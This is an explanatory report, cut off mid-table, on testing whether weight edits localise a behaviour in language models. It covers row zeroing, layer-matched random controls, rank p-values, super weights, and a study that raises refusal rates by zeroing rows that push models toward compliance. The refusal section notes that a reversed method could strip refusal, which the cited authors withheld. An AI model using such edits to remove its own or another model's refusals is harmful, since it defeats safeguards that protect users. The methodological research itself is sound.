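# Testing Whether an Edit Localises a Behaviour: Sufficiency, Specificity and Random Controls at Matched Depth

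## What it takes to say that a behaviour sits in particular weights

Localising a behaviour in a neural network means finding out which parts of the trained network produce it. Researchers mostly study language models, which compute how likely each possible *token* (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. A researcher changes a few of these weights, sees the model start or stop doing something, such as refusing harmful requests, and concludes that the behaviour sits in them.

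Much practical work relies on conclusions of this kind. Engineers delete weights that look unimportant to make a model cheaper to run, and safety researchers try to install or remove single behaviours by editing the parts that seem to carry them. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) observe in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that both practices assume the method for identifying the important parts identifies them correctly, and that people rarely test this assumption directly.

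A change in behaviour supports only a narrow claim by itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If replacing the activity at some layer changes how often a model refuses, a researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Calling that layer *the* mechanism of refusal goes further than the evidence. Intervening at another layer might have had the same effect, or the change might have damaged everything the model does, including refusal.

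### Layers, heads and rows

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small, 4,096 in Mistral-7B) and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer contains *attention heads* and an *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so the computation at the last word can use a name ten words earlier. The MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the list, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the list back to its original length. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the whole as a shared channel, the *residual stream*, which is a running sum. Each component reads the sum so far and adds its output to it, so a head in layer 2 can affect layer 20 directly. After the last layer, the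 model turns the sum into a score (a *logit*) for every possible next token.

Heads and MLP blocks do much of their arithmetic with weight matrices, in the form y = Wx + b. Here x is the incoming list of numbers, W a grid of weights, b a list of constants called biases, and y the outgoing list. One *row* of W (some papers say *neuron row*) produces one number of y. Let W have the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), let b = (1, −1), and let x = (3, 1). Then

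y = (2·3 − 1·1 + 1, 1·3 + 3·1 − 1) = (6, 5).

*Row zeroing* sets all the weights of a row, and its bias, to zero. Zeroing the first row changes y to (0, 5). For any input, the first number is now 0 and the second is unchanged. (If the bias were left in place, the first number would always be 1.) The edit is permanent and acts on every prompt. Eswar and colleagues point out that the edited model file loads and runs like any other.

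In the MLP blocks of many recent models, each internal number, which several papers call a neuron, is the product of two rows' outputs, one from a "gate" matrix and one from an "up" matrix, so zeroing either row removes it. Removing an attention head takes more care because all the heads in a layer pass their outputs through one shared matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the result after the mixing, which removed a little of every head instead of removing only the intended head.

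Row zeroing is one kind of *ablation*, which means removing a part of a network, by zeroing it or replacing its output, to see what changes. Other interventions leave the weights alone and alter the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it runs:

- Zeroing an activation replaces a part's output with 0. The model may never have met an exact 0 there in training, so some of the damage may come from the strangeness of the state.
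- Mean replacement puts in the part's average output over many prompts. This removes whatever is particular to the present prompt and keeps what is common to all of them.
- Activation patching saves a part's output on one prompt and writes it into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in", which picks out the parts that deal with the landmark and passes over those that deal with English grammar.
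- Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, or to a part's output, to push the model towards a behaviour.

The researcher first has to choose which parts of the network to edit. A *selector* is a scoring rule that ranks rows or other parts by supposed importance. A simple selector uses the size of the weights. *Attribution*, a more elaborate method, passes signals backward through the network from a chosen output and scores how much each part contributed to it. To detect general damage, researchers commonly track *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is roughly as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

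### Five claims and a network of four units

"The behaviour sits in these weights" can mean at least five things, and a toy network is enough to pull them apart. The toy receives two facts about a prompt: h is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not, and q is 1 if the prompt contains a sum to work out. It has four units. A and B both equal h, C equals q, and G equals 1 on every prompt. From these it computes two scores:

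refusal = A + B + 2G − 2

arithmetic = C + 2G − 2

The toy refuses when the refusal score is 1 or more, and works out the sum when the arithmetic score is 1 or more. When G has its usual value of 1, the refusal score is A + B and the arithmetic score is C. The table gives the scores after either adding 1 to a unit or zeroing it, on a harmless sum (h = 0, q = 1) and on a harmful request without a sum (h = 1, q = 0).

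| Unit edited | Harmless sum, 1 added: refusal | Harmful request, unit zeroed: refusal | Harmless sum, unit zeroed: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 0 | −1 |

An edit is *sufficient* for a behaviour if making it is enough to produce that behaviour. Adding 1 to either A or B makes the toy refuse a harmless sum. This does not show that the edited part contains the behaviour. Suppose the toy had a fifth unit, D, that was connected to the refusal score but never switched on by any prompt. Adding 1 to D would produce a refusal, although D plays no part in the unedited toy's refusals. This can also happen in real models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which patching changed a model's answer through a route the model had not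 been using.

*Sufficiency of a component* is a stricter condition, which requires the part to still produce the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this definition, and *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of proteins, runs the test by zeroing everything outside a chosen set. Unit A fails the test because, with B, C and G at zero, a harmful request yields a refusal score of 1 − 2 = −1. A and G together pass, since 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and so do B and G. The test is informative only for small sets, because a whole model is trivially sufficient for everything it does, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes.

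*Necessity* means that the behaviour fails when the part is removed. If either A or B is zeroed, the toy still refuses harmful requests because the other part remains. Neither part is necessary on its own, but the pair is. This is an example of *redundancy*, where several different sets of parts can each produce or support the same behaviour. An experimenter who only removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that A and B have nothing to do with refusal.

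A similar problem makes necessity hard to measure in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until an ablation disables the main head and then take over part of its work. In one study they cite, this compensation made up for about 70% of the missing part's contribution, so the part looked less than a third as important as it was. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a more modest explanation, based on four models judging whether statements are true. Many units downstream of the main one constantly counteract its signal, in proportion to the signal's strength. An ablation that weakens the signal also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. The paper also shows that zeroing and mean replacement remove different amounts of the signal depending on the prompt, so two ablations of the same unit can give different results.

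Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how common the A-and-B pattern is in three small language models. Each question required two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and patched in their values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba, in this example). In 28 of 32 cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the correct one; patching 12 random neurons from the same layers never had this effect. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the preference alone. Such pairs were rarer where the model had been confident of its answer (4 of 13 cases, against 13 of 15 where it had not), though Yavuz chose the confidence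 cutoff after looking at some of the data.

The random neurons in that experiment test *location specificity*, the main subject of this report, which means that the same edit on other, comparable parts does not produce the effect. In the toy example, adding 1 to C leaves the refusal score at 0, so the effect of editing A depends on where the edit falls. But editing B or G works as well as editing A, so two of A's three possible stand-ins reproduce the effect, and A is hardly special by that standard. A large model has hundreds of thousands of rows, and a random draw will seldom land on the few that could replace the chosen ones. An effect can therefore be both location-specific and redundant, as Eswar and colleagues report for refusal.

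Which control is comparable depends on the edit. For steering, it is a push of the same size in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) includes this control. Pushing a model along its "language direction" made 99.4% of its output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. Without the random push, one could not rule out that any large enough push changes the output language.

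*Behaviour specificity* means that the edit changes the target behaviour much more than other behaviours. Adding 1 to A passes this test because the arithmetic score does not change. Zeroing G fails because it ends arithmetic as well as refusal. An experimenter who measured only refusal would think G the best candidate in the network, since zeroing A or B does not end refusal. But G has *general importance*, meaning that most of what the network does depends on it. Li and Subramani note that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. Measuring other behaviours alongside the target guards against this mistake. The strictest version, a double dissociation, uses two behaviours and two sets of parts, and requires each set to matter mainly for its own behaviour.

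Another of Yavuz's experiments produced something close to G in a real model. A 600-million-parameter model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones from the same layers changed almost nothing. When Yavuz instead replaced the selected neurons' values with those they took on *other* capital questions, the preference barely moved. The neurons put out nearly the same values on every question. The model depends on that steady signal, but nothing suggests that the signal contains information about a particular capital, such as Paris. G would give the same result, since it is always 1. Patching it from another prompt does nothing, while zeroing it does severe damage. A random control cannot distinguish such a signal from localised knowledge of capitals, because most random parts really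 are less important than G.

The literature on fact editing uses "specificity" differently, to mean that unrelated facts stay unchanged. A fact edit changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question, for instance placing the Eiffel Tower in New York. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) scores specificity by asking about a neighbouring subject, such as the Louvre, and *Relation Also Knows* (2024) adds questions about other facts concerning the edited subject. Both tests measure behaviour specificity in the sense above. An edit could score perfectly on both even if many other edits, at many different layers, worked equally well.

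### Why the random parts must come from the same layers

Testing location specificity by making the same edit to parts drawn at random from the whole model is a problem, because damage to some layers harms the model far more than damage to others. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, compressed the weights of GPT-2 Small one layer at a time. The unedited model had a perplexity of 23. Compressing any one of layers 6 to 10 raised it to between 26 and 29, while compressing the first layer, layer 0, raised it to 1,539,140. Their crude compression method inflates the absolute figures, but the pattern held across settings. When they deleted whole layers of LLaMA-2-7B one by one, 21 of the 31 deletions they tested each raised perplexity by less than 0.5. The differences between layers are smaller in some models. In Mistral-7B, removing 90% of the weights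 from any single layer was not catastrophic.

A set of parts may therefore have its effect entirely because of the layers it comes from. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) studied how the model OLMo 1B continues sequences such as the days of the week, which it does with 80.5% accuracy. Xu picked the five heads whose attention pattern best matched the task, all of which were in layer 0, and removing them reduced accuracy to zero. Removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average over ten draws, so most of the effect comes from losing any five heads in that layer. For a task in another model, Pythia 1B, the chosen heads lay between layers 4 and 11. Removing them lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it at all. If Xu had drawn the OLMo controls from the whole model, most of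 them would have been in layers where heads matter much less, and the chosen layer-0 heads would have looked far more special than they are.

The error can also occur in the opposite direction. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports five trials that each removed six random layers from a small Qwen model. The one trial that removed layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370, and the others averaged 350. Compared with a control like that, almost any selection that avoids layer 0 will seem harmless.

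Selectors make the problem worse because they tend to pick rows at particular depths. Eswar and colleagues found that attribution scores tended to select rows in early and middle layers, whereas scores based on weight size tended to select rows in late ones. Comparing either selection with random rows from any layer therefore partly compares depths.

A *layer-matched random control* removes that difference. It is a random set of parts with the same number in each layer as the chosen set. If the chosen set has 40 rows in layer 3 and 10 in layer 17, each control set has 40 random rows from layer 3 and 10 from layer 17. The researcher makes the same edit to each control set and scores it on the same prompts, so the sets differ only in which parts they contain within each layer. Huang sensibly adds that a control set may not include any of the chosen parts, since it would then produce some of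 the effect being tested.

If the control sets do as well as the chosen set, the selector has found the right layers at most. If they fail, the result shows only that the choice of parts within those layers matters. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) lists two trivial explanations that a study of this type has to exclude: damage to one critical layer, and general disruption from removing weights. Matched controls exclude both, but they don't exclude the case of a unit like G, which is unusual within its layer because so much depends on it. The chosen parts may also differ from the random ones in ways other than depth, such as how strongly they fire.

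### How many random draws are enough

Suppose a researcher draws R random sets, and b of them do at least as well as the chosen set. The usual summary is the rank p-value,

p = (b + 1)/(R + 1).

If the chosen set is just one more random draw, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all R + 1 sets from best to worst. Its chance of finishing among the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(R + 1). A small p means that a random set would rarely rank so high.

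Since b cannot fall below 0, the number of draws puts a floor under p:

| Random sets (R) | p if none matches the chosen set | p if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 250 | 1/251 ≈ 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001 | 0.002 |

A comparison with three random sets cannot reach the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. Twenty random sets are just enough, provided none of them matches or beats the chosen set.

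The added ones in (b + 1)/(R + 1) keep the p-value above zero, whereas b/R gives p = 0 whenever every random set falls short. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show the problem with the example of a geneticist who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests can remove them. The formula with the added ones is exact when all the random sets are different and slightly conservative when the same set can be drawn twice.

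The rank p-value does not reflect how far ahead the chosen set is. If the best of three random sets produces refusal 1% of the time and the chosen set does so 80% of the time, the p-value is 0.25, the same as if the best random set had reached 79%. Studies often use few random draws because each one may require editing the model and rerunning the whole evaluation. With so few draws, a wide gap that recurs across several models or types of prompt is better evidence than the rank. The calculation also assumes that the selection process gave the chosen set no built-in advantage on the test prompts. Parts selected for doing well on certain prompts have such an advantage over random parts on those prompts, so the comparison should use prompts that played no role in the selection.

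## Rows that matter to everything the model does

A model needs some of its parts for nearly everything it does, as the toy network needed unit G. Eswar and colleagues first check whether a selector can distinguish the rows a model needs for predicting ordinary text from the rows it doesn't need. They then ask whether the selector can find the rows behind refusal.

### Removing rows from either end of a ranking

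A selector's scores put all the rows of a model into one ranking. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 rows, not counting the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back. *Least-first removal* zeroes the lowest-ranked k% of rows, and *most-first removal* zeroes the highest-ranked k%. Eswar and colleagues did both in steps of 5%, up to 90%, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text without any retraining. If the ranking is right, least-first removal does little harm and most-first removal does a lot. The *validity gap* combines the two results at the same k:

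validity gap = perplexity after most-first removal − perplexity after least-first removal

They tried seven selectors on five models, which have between 1 and 12 billion weights:

- Random gives each row an arbitrary score.
- Magnitude takes the average size of the row's weights.
- Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it meets, and adds up the results over the row.
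- MeanActivation takes the average size of the row's output.
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) is an attribution method. It starts from the model's prediction of the next token and shares out the credit backward, layer by layer, according to how much each part contributed.
- IG (integrated gradients) is also an attribution method. It moves from a zero baseline to the actual values in 16 steps, measures at each step how strongly the output responds to small changes, and adds up the responses.
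- Consensus-2 averages a row's positions in the LRP and IG rankings.

The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows zeroed. The unedited model has a perplexity of 10.6 and an average accuracy of 67.1% over eight standard tasks. The stability column compares the rankings computed from 8 and from 128 passages of text, and a value of 1 means the order is the same.

| Selector | Perplexity, least-first | Perplexity, most-first | Validity gap | Stability | Accuracy, least-first |
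|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | – | 31.6% |
| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 | – | 30.8% |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 0.9998 | 28.5% |
| MeanActivation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 0.994 | 29.9% |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 0.913 | 29.2% |
| IG | 98 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 0.965 | 38.3% |
| Consensus-2 | 66 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 0.945 | 39.2% |

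Removing the rows chosen by the three attribution-based selectors raises perplexity far less than removing those chosen by the others, but all of these edited models are still badly damaged. LRP's perplexity is about 900 times lower than that of random removal, but its accuracy is no better. At 10% removal, the choice of selector matters more in practice. IG's edited model still answers 58.4% of the questions correctly, against 32.5% for LRP's and 31.3% for the random one.

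The validity gap summarises this table poorly, because the most-first perplexities are so large that they almost entirely determine it. The least-first perplexities are more informative. LRP has the largest gap, although its least-first perplexity is more than eight times IG's. Magnitude has a gap of nearly a million, although removing the rows it ranks lowest does more damage than removing random ones. Eswar and colleagues subtract one perplexity from the other partly to cancel the damage from zeroing any rows at all. But with a random ranking the two removals are the same experiment, so the gap should be near zero. The table's value of −116,854 gives an idea of the noise at these perplexities. Eswar and colleagues advise reading the most extreme values only as a sign that the model has collapsed.

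### Stable rankings can be wrong

The full set of removals takes several hours of computing per model. Checking whether a selector produces the same ranking from different amounts of text takes less computing, but the table gives little evidence that a reproducible ranking is a reliable one. Wanda's ranking hardly changes between 8 and 128 passages, and MeanActivation's changes only slightly, yet the rows they rank lowest include many that the model needs. LRP has the least stable ranking of the five selectors that use text, but removing its lowest-ranked rows first gives a perplexity more than a hundred times lower than doing the same with Wanda or MeanActivation.

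In Qwen3-8B, too, Wanda's ranking is almost perfectly stable, but removing its bottom 30% does more damage than removing its top 30%. The stability probably comes from the weights, which do not change with the text. More text did not improve the ranking on LLaMA-3.1-8B either, where its least-first perplexity rose from about 197,000 with 8 passages to 360,000 with 128.

Instability is no virtue, of course. IG's ranking is more stable than LRP's and its least-first result is better. Stability just measures something else.

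### Random rows at the same depths

Because layers differ, random rows from the whole model are a weak comparison here too. *Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that how well each layer tolerates deletions also depends on the rule used to choose the weights. Since LRP and IG place most importance in early and middle layers, their lowest-ranked rows should come disproportionately from later ones. The two methods could therefore do well by sparing the more sensitive layers, even if their choice of rows within each layer were no better than random.

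Eswar and colleagues ran layer-matched random controls for both methods. The relevant figures are spread over several of their tables. Put together, the least-first perplexities at 30% are:

| Model and selector | Selector's own rows | Random rows, same number per layer | Random rows from anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP | 830 | 459 | 762,286 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, IG | 98 | 1,301 | 762,286 |
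| Qwen3-8B, LRP | 724 | 649 | 7.19 million |
| Qwen3-8B, IG | 229 | 3,239 | 7.19 million |

In both models, removing random rows at LRP's depths does slightly less damage than removing the rows LRP chose. Each control has a single figure with no spread, which is too little to conclude that LRP chooses worse than chance, but nothing here suggests that it chooses better. On this measure, LRP's whole advantage over unrestricted random rows comes from how it distributes its removals over the layers.

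IG differs in that the identity of the rows clearly matters, although depth contributes more. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing random rows at IG's depths gives a perplexity about 590 times lower than removing random rows without matching depth, and removing IG's own rows lowers it by a further factor of 13. On Qwen3-8B the two factors are about 2,200 and 14.

Another of the paper's controls fits this reading. Averaging LRP's ranking with a shuffled copy of IG's effectively adds noise to LRP's ranking, yet it lowered perplexity from 830 to 119 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 724 to 276 on Qwen3-8B. Noise would be unlikely to help if the detailed order of LRP's ranking were a good guide to which rows the model can do without.

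The control may hold more than depth fixed. Eswar and colleagues use "layer" to mean a single weight matrix, and LLaMA-3.1-8B has seven of these in each of its 32 blocks. This usage suggests that they copied the counts matrix by matrix. If so, the controls also kept the split between attention and MLP matrices, and part of LRP's advantage could come from sparing one kind of matrix.

The paper instead compares both LLaMA controls, 459 and 1,301, with Consensus-2's 66, and concludes that depth alone does not explain Consensus-2's result. This is reasonable, though the natural control for Consensus-2 would be random rows at its own depths, which the tables of controls do not include. The paper does not compare LRP with LRP's control. It therefore credits all three attribution-based selectors with identifying dispensable *rows* orders of magnitude more accurately than the baselines, although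 the evidence shows only that LRP identifies dispensable layers.

Even that is useful, since scores can distribute removals badly across layers. *PALS* (2026), a study of how to delete weights from language models, set each layer's share of the deletions by the size of its gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error reacts to small changes in the weights. This gave a perplexity of 47.3, and a variant that also used the size of the weights gave 38.6. Random shares within five percentage points of the target did better, at 24.4. These experiments did not zero whole rows, so the figures are not comparable with those above, but a selector's choice of layers evidently needs testing as much as its choice of rows.

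### Single rows with enormous effects

Removing 30% of a model at once hides how unevenly importance is spread among its rows. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported an early example in a 12-layer version of the language model RoBERTa. Disabling 24 numbers, two in each layer and always at the same position, raised the model's *loss* (the natural logarithm of perplexity) almost fourfold. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary positions had almost no effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found individual weights whose removal raises perplexity by three orders of magnitude.

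Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in five models. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B, or three in Llama-3-8B, made perplexity too large for the computer to represent. For five other models they had no published super-weight positions, so they zeroed the two largest weights of the relevant kind, which changed nothing. Large weights are therefore not necessarily important. It remains unknown whether the second five models have super weights elsewhere.

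Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) ran a larger study, *Structure is not mechanism*, which tested whole rows and included a same-layer control. It covered 22 models, six of which process DNA sequences instead of text. They looked at the last matrix of the MLP block, usually called the "down" matrix, each row of which writes one number into the residual stream. A *high-gain row* is one whose output peaks far above that of its neighbours. For most of the models, the peak had to be at least five times the layer's median. They fixed one such row per model before measuring any effects, and drew five random rows from the same layer as controls. Then they suppressed each row separately, first by half and then completely, and recorded the relative change in loss.

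The high-gain row did more damage than the median control in 18 of the 22 models at half suppression, and in 20 at full suppression. The median gap was small, at 0.60% of the loss at half suppression and 0.88% at full. But fully suppressing the chosen row had effects ranging from a 0.79% fall in loss to a 699% rise. (The methods section also gives a 13.2% fall for the chosen row of DNABERT-2, a DNA model, which is outside that range.) For a model with a loss of 2.5, or a perplexity of about 12.2, a 0.88% rise in loss would increase perplexity to 12.5, and a 699% rise would increase it to about 470 million.

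With five controls, the rank p-value for a single model cannot fall below 1/6. The 22 models together provide better evidence. An unremarkable row would beat the median of five random ones half the time, and the chance of doing so in at least 20 of 22 independent trials is about 0.00006. Several models belong to the same families, so the trials are not independent, but the tendency is still hard to attribute to chance.

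By the study's measure, random rows also have much smaller weights than the high-gain row, so Tzanakakis and colleagues also tested the five largest other rows in each layer. Zeroing one of these raised the loss by a median of only 0.11%, and zeroing the high-gain row did more damage than zeroing the typical large row in 19 of the 22 models. In most of the models, then, neither depth nor size explains the high-gain row's effect.

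### What rare, catastrophic rows do to a random control

When a few rows have enormous effects and nearly all the others have none, the result of a random control depends heavily on how many rows it contains. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the text model with the 699% rise, Tzanakakis and colleagues then tested 36 of the 2,048 rows in the chosen row's layer and found a second catastrophic row, number 161, whose removal raised the loss by 287%. If it is the only other such row in the layer, five random controls would include it in about one experiment in 400. In the rest, the controls would have almost no effect and the chosen row would look unique. When row 161 was included, the mean effect of the controls would jump to about 57% while their median stayed near zero. A handful of random rows can therefore show that most rows are harmless, but not that the chosen row is the only important one.

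Large sets have the opposite problem. If a model has m indispensable rows, a random 30% of all rows misses every one of them with probability 0.7^m, which is 49% for two such rows and less than 3% for ten. With ten, random removal will nearly always wreck the model, and a selector that spares those rows will beat it by a huge margin even if it orders the remaining million at random. This may partly explain why random removal does so badly in the test by Eswar and colleagues. IG's thirteenfold advantage over random rows at the same depths might also depend on a small number of rows that IG spares, so the perplexities alone do not show that it ranks the great majority of rows correctly.

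Rows also interact, which a test of one row at a time will miss. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for small sets of outputs, mostly from down matrices, that make the model collapse when silenced together. They found sets of 3 to 45 outputs. In Llama-3.2-1B, silencing any three of the four critical outputs raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but silencing all four raised it to 1.6 million. These outputs are redundant, like units A and B in the toy network, but here the whole model depends on them. Random silencing would almost never hit all four. In three models with 70 billion weights or slightly more, silencing up to 1,000 random outputs raised perplexity only gradually.

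Removing a second row can also cancel the damage from removing the first. In SmolLM2-1.7B, removing row 161 alone raised the loss by 287% and removing row 749 alone raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. Tzanakakis and colleagues got the same values when they repeated the measurement with separately written code, and they offer no explanation for the cancellation. An experimenter who tested only the pair would have concluded that neither row mattered much.

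### General importance and particular behaviours

Qin and colleagues silenced the critical outputs in those same three large models, between three and seven per model, and then measured seven abilities. Scores fell to zero on all seven abilities, including mathematics, programming, following instructions and recalling facts. Someone who tested only mathematics, even with random outputs as a control, would have concluded that mathematics was localised in a handful of rows.

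A DNA model called GENERator suggests what such a row may contribute. Tzanakakis and colleagues removed the contribution of its high-gain row at selected positions in the sequence. Removing it everywhere raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Removing it only at the marker that opens every sequence raised the loss to 8.722, while removing it everywhere else raised the loss only to 6.386. The model reads from left to right, so at the opening marker it has not yet seen any of the sequence, and the row's output there must be the same every time. The model's predictions therefore depend on an output that cannot contain information about a particular stretch of DNA. In this respect, the row is very similar to unit G in the toy network.

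A model can keep some abilities even when its perplexity is very high. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They point out that a model that can no longer write sensible text can still pick the most likely of four fixed answers.

Perplexity can also barely change when a behaviour is lost, because it is an average over ordinary text. Suppose some rows matter only for refusals, and refusals account for one token in 10,000 of the test text. If removing those rows raised the loss on these tokens by 5, the average loss would rise by 0.0005 and perplexity by 0.05%, which is too little to notice. A selector would therefore pass the test even if it ranked the rows behind refusal as dispensable or had no information about refusal. Eswar and colleagues accept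 that success on perplexity does not imply success on a specific behaviour. For refusal they use a different score, which contrasts harmful with harmless requests and penalises rows of general importance.

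## Making a model refuse by zeroing selected rows

In the second half of their study, Eswar and colleagues look for rows whose zeroing makes a model refuse harmful requests it would otherwise answer. They then test whether zeroing random rows at the same depths has the same effect. They use instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. These models already refuse some harmful requests, so the edit aims to make refusal more frequent.

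### How the method chooses rows

The method needs pairs of prompts that differ in harmfulness and in little else. For *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built roughly such pairs by having GPT-4o, a language model, rewrite each of 1,300 ordinary instructions for five topics: hate speech, crime, sexual content, medical advice and legal advice. The rewritten prompts keep a similar sentence structure, so "list three uses of vinegar" might become "list three ways of robbing a shop". Eswar and colleagues treat the rewritten prompts as harmful and the originals as benign, although a request for medical or legal advice can be harmless. The two prompts in a pair also differ in topic, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of topic from that of harm.

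Eswar and colleagues define a *refusal margin* at the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. They drew up two lists of at most 40 phrases each. One holds openings of refusals, such as "Unfortunately" and "I must decline", and the other holds openings of compliant answers, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". The margin compares the logits of the first tokens of these phrases:

m = average logit of refusal openings − average logit of compliance openings

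A positive margin means that the model leans towards refusing. The paper's algorithm uses this formula, but the main text uses the highest logit on each list instead of the average, which can change the margin's sign. Suppose "Unfortunately" has a logit of 5, "I" has 1, and "Sure" and "Absolutely" have 4 each. The margin is 3 − 4 = −1 with averages and 5 − 4 = 1 with maxima.

LRP or IG then scores how much each row contributed to the margin on 64 of the pairs. A row with a negative score pushes the model towards complying. Eswar and colleagues keep only these negative contributions, average their size over the harmful prompts, and rank the rows within each layer from 0 (the weakest push towards compliance) to 1 (the strongest). They repeat this for the benign prompts and subtract:

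C = compliance rank on harmful prompts − compliance rank on benign prompts

C is high for a row that helps the model comply with harmful requests in particular, and near zero for a row that helps it comply with every request.

Some rows with a high C also matter for writing ordinary text, and zeroing them would damage the model. The final score therefore includes a penalty:

S = C − λL

Here L is the row's rank, again from 0 to 1, for importance in predicting ordinary text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The edit zeroes the k% of rows with the highest S. Three invented rows show the effect at λ = 0.5:

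| Row | Compliance rank, harmful | Compliance rank, benign | C | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| R | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

The method selects P because Q promotes compliance on every kind of prompt and R matters too much to ordinary text. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 2% of rows that LRP ranked highest for hate speech in LLaMA-3.1-8B, raising the penalty λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and increased refusals of harmful prompts.

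They tried six values of λ and six of k (from 0.5% to 10%), 36 settings in all. For each combination of model, selector and topic, they report the setting that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts, among those where the model refused at most 10% of benign prompts and its perplexity was at most 100. One of the 70 combinations had no useful setting within these limits, so they relaxed its limit on benign refusals.

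The refusal rate is defined on the 500 harmful test prompts for each topic. They therefore seem to have picked the setting on the same prompts that supply the published result, and the best of 36 settings will look a little better than it really is. The bias is probably small, since the six settings they list for LRP and hate speech give refusal rates from 61.0% to 81.4%, all well above the unedited model's 48.8%.

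### The zeroed rows favour compliance

This method zeroes rows that push the model towards answering. Suppose the logit for "Sure" is 6 and the logit for "Unfortunately" is 5, and the selected rows contribute 2 of the 6. Zeroing them lowers the logit for "Sure" to 4, so the model begins with "Unfortunately" instead. The unedited rows produce the logit of 5 and everything the model writes after its first word. The edit can therefore be sufficient for refusal even if the edited rows encode nothing about refusal.

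Eswar and colleagues nevertheless describe the selected rows as refusal-specific. It fits the procedure better to say that these rows help the model answer prompts on a sensitive topic more than they help it answer ordinary ones. If some rows store refusal, they should have positive scores, and zeroing them should make the model refuse less. Eswar and colleagues note that a reversed version of their method could in principle remove refusal, but for safety reasons they release only the edits that install it.

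Most of the selected rows are in the MLP blocks. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, 77.6% of the rows that LRP ranks in the top 1% belong to the gate and up matrices, and about 15% are attention rows.

### Refusals on LLaMA-3.1-8B

A small classifier trained to recognise refusals labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Before the edit, LLaMA-3.1-8B's refusal rate on the harmful test prompts ranged from 2.4% for legal advice to 48.8% for hate speech. The table gives the percentage it refused after each edit, at the best setting for each selector.

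| Topic | LRP | IG | Consensus-2 | MeanActivation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
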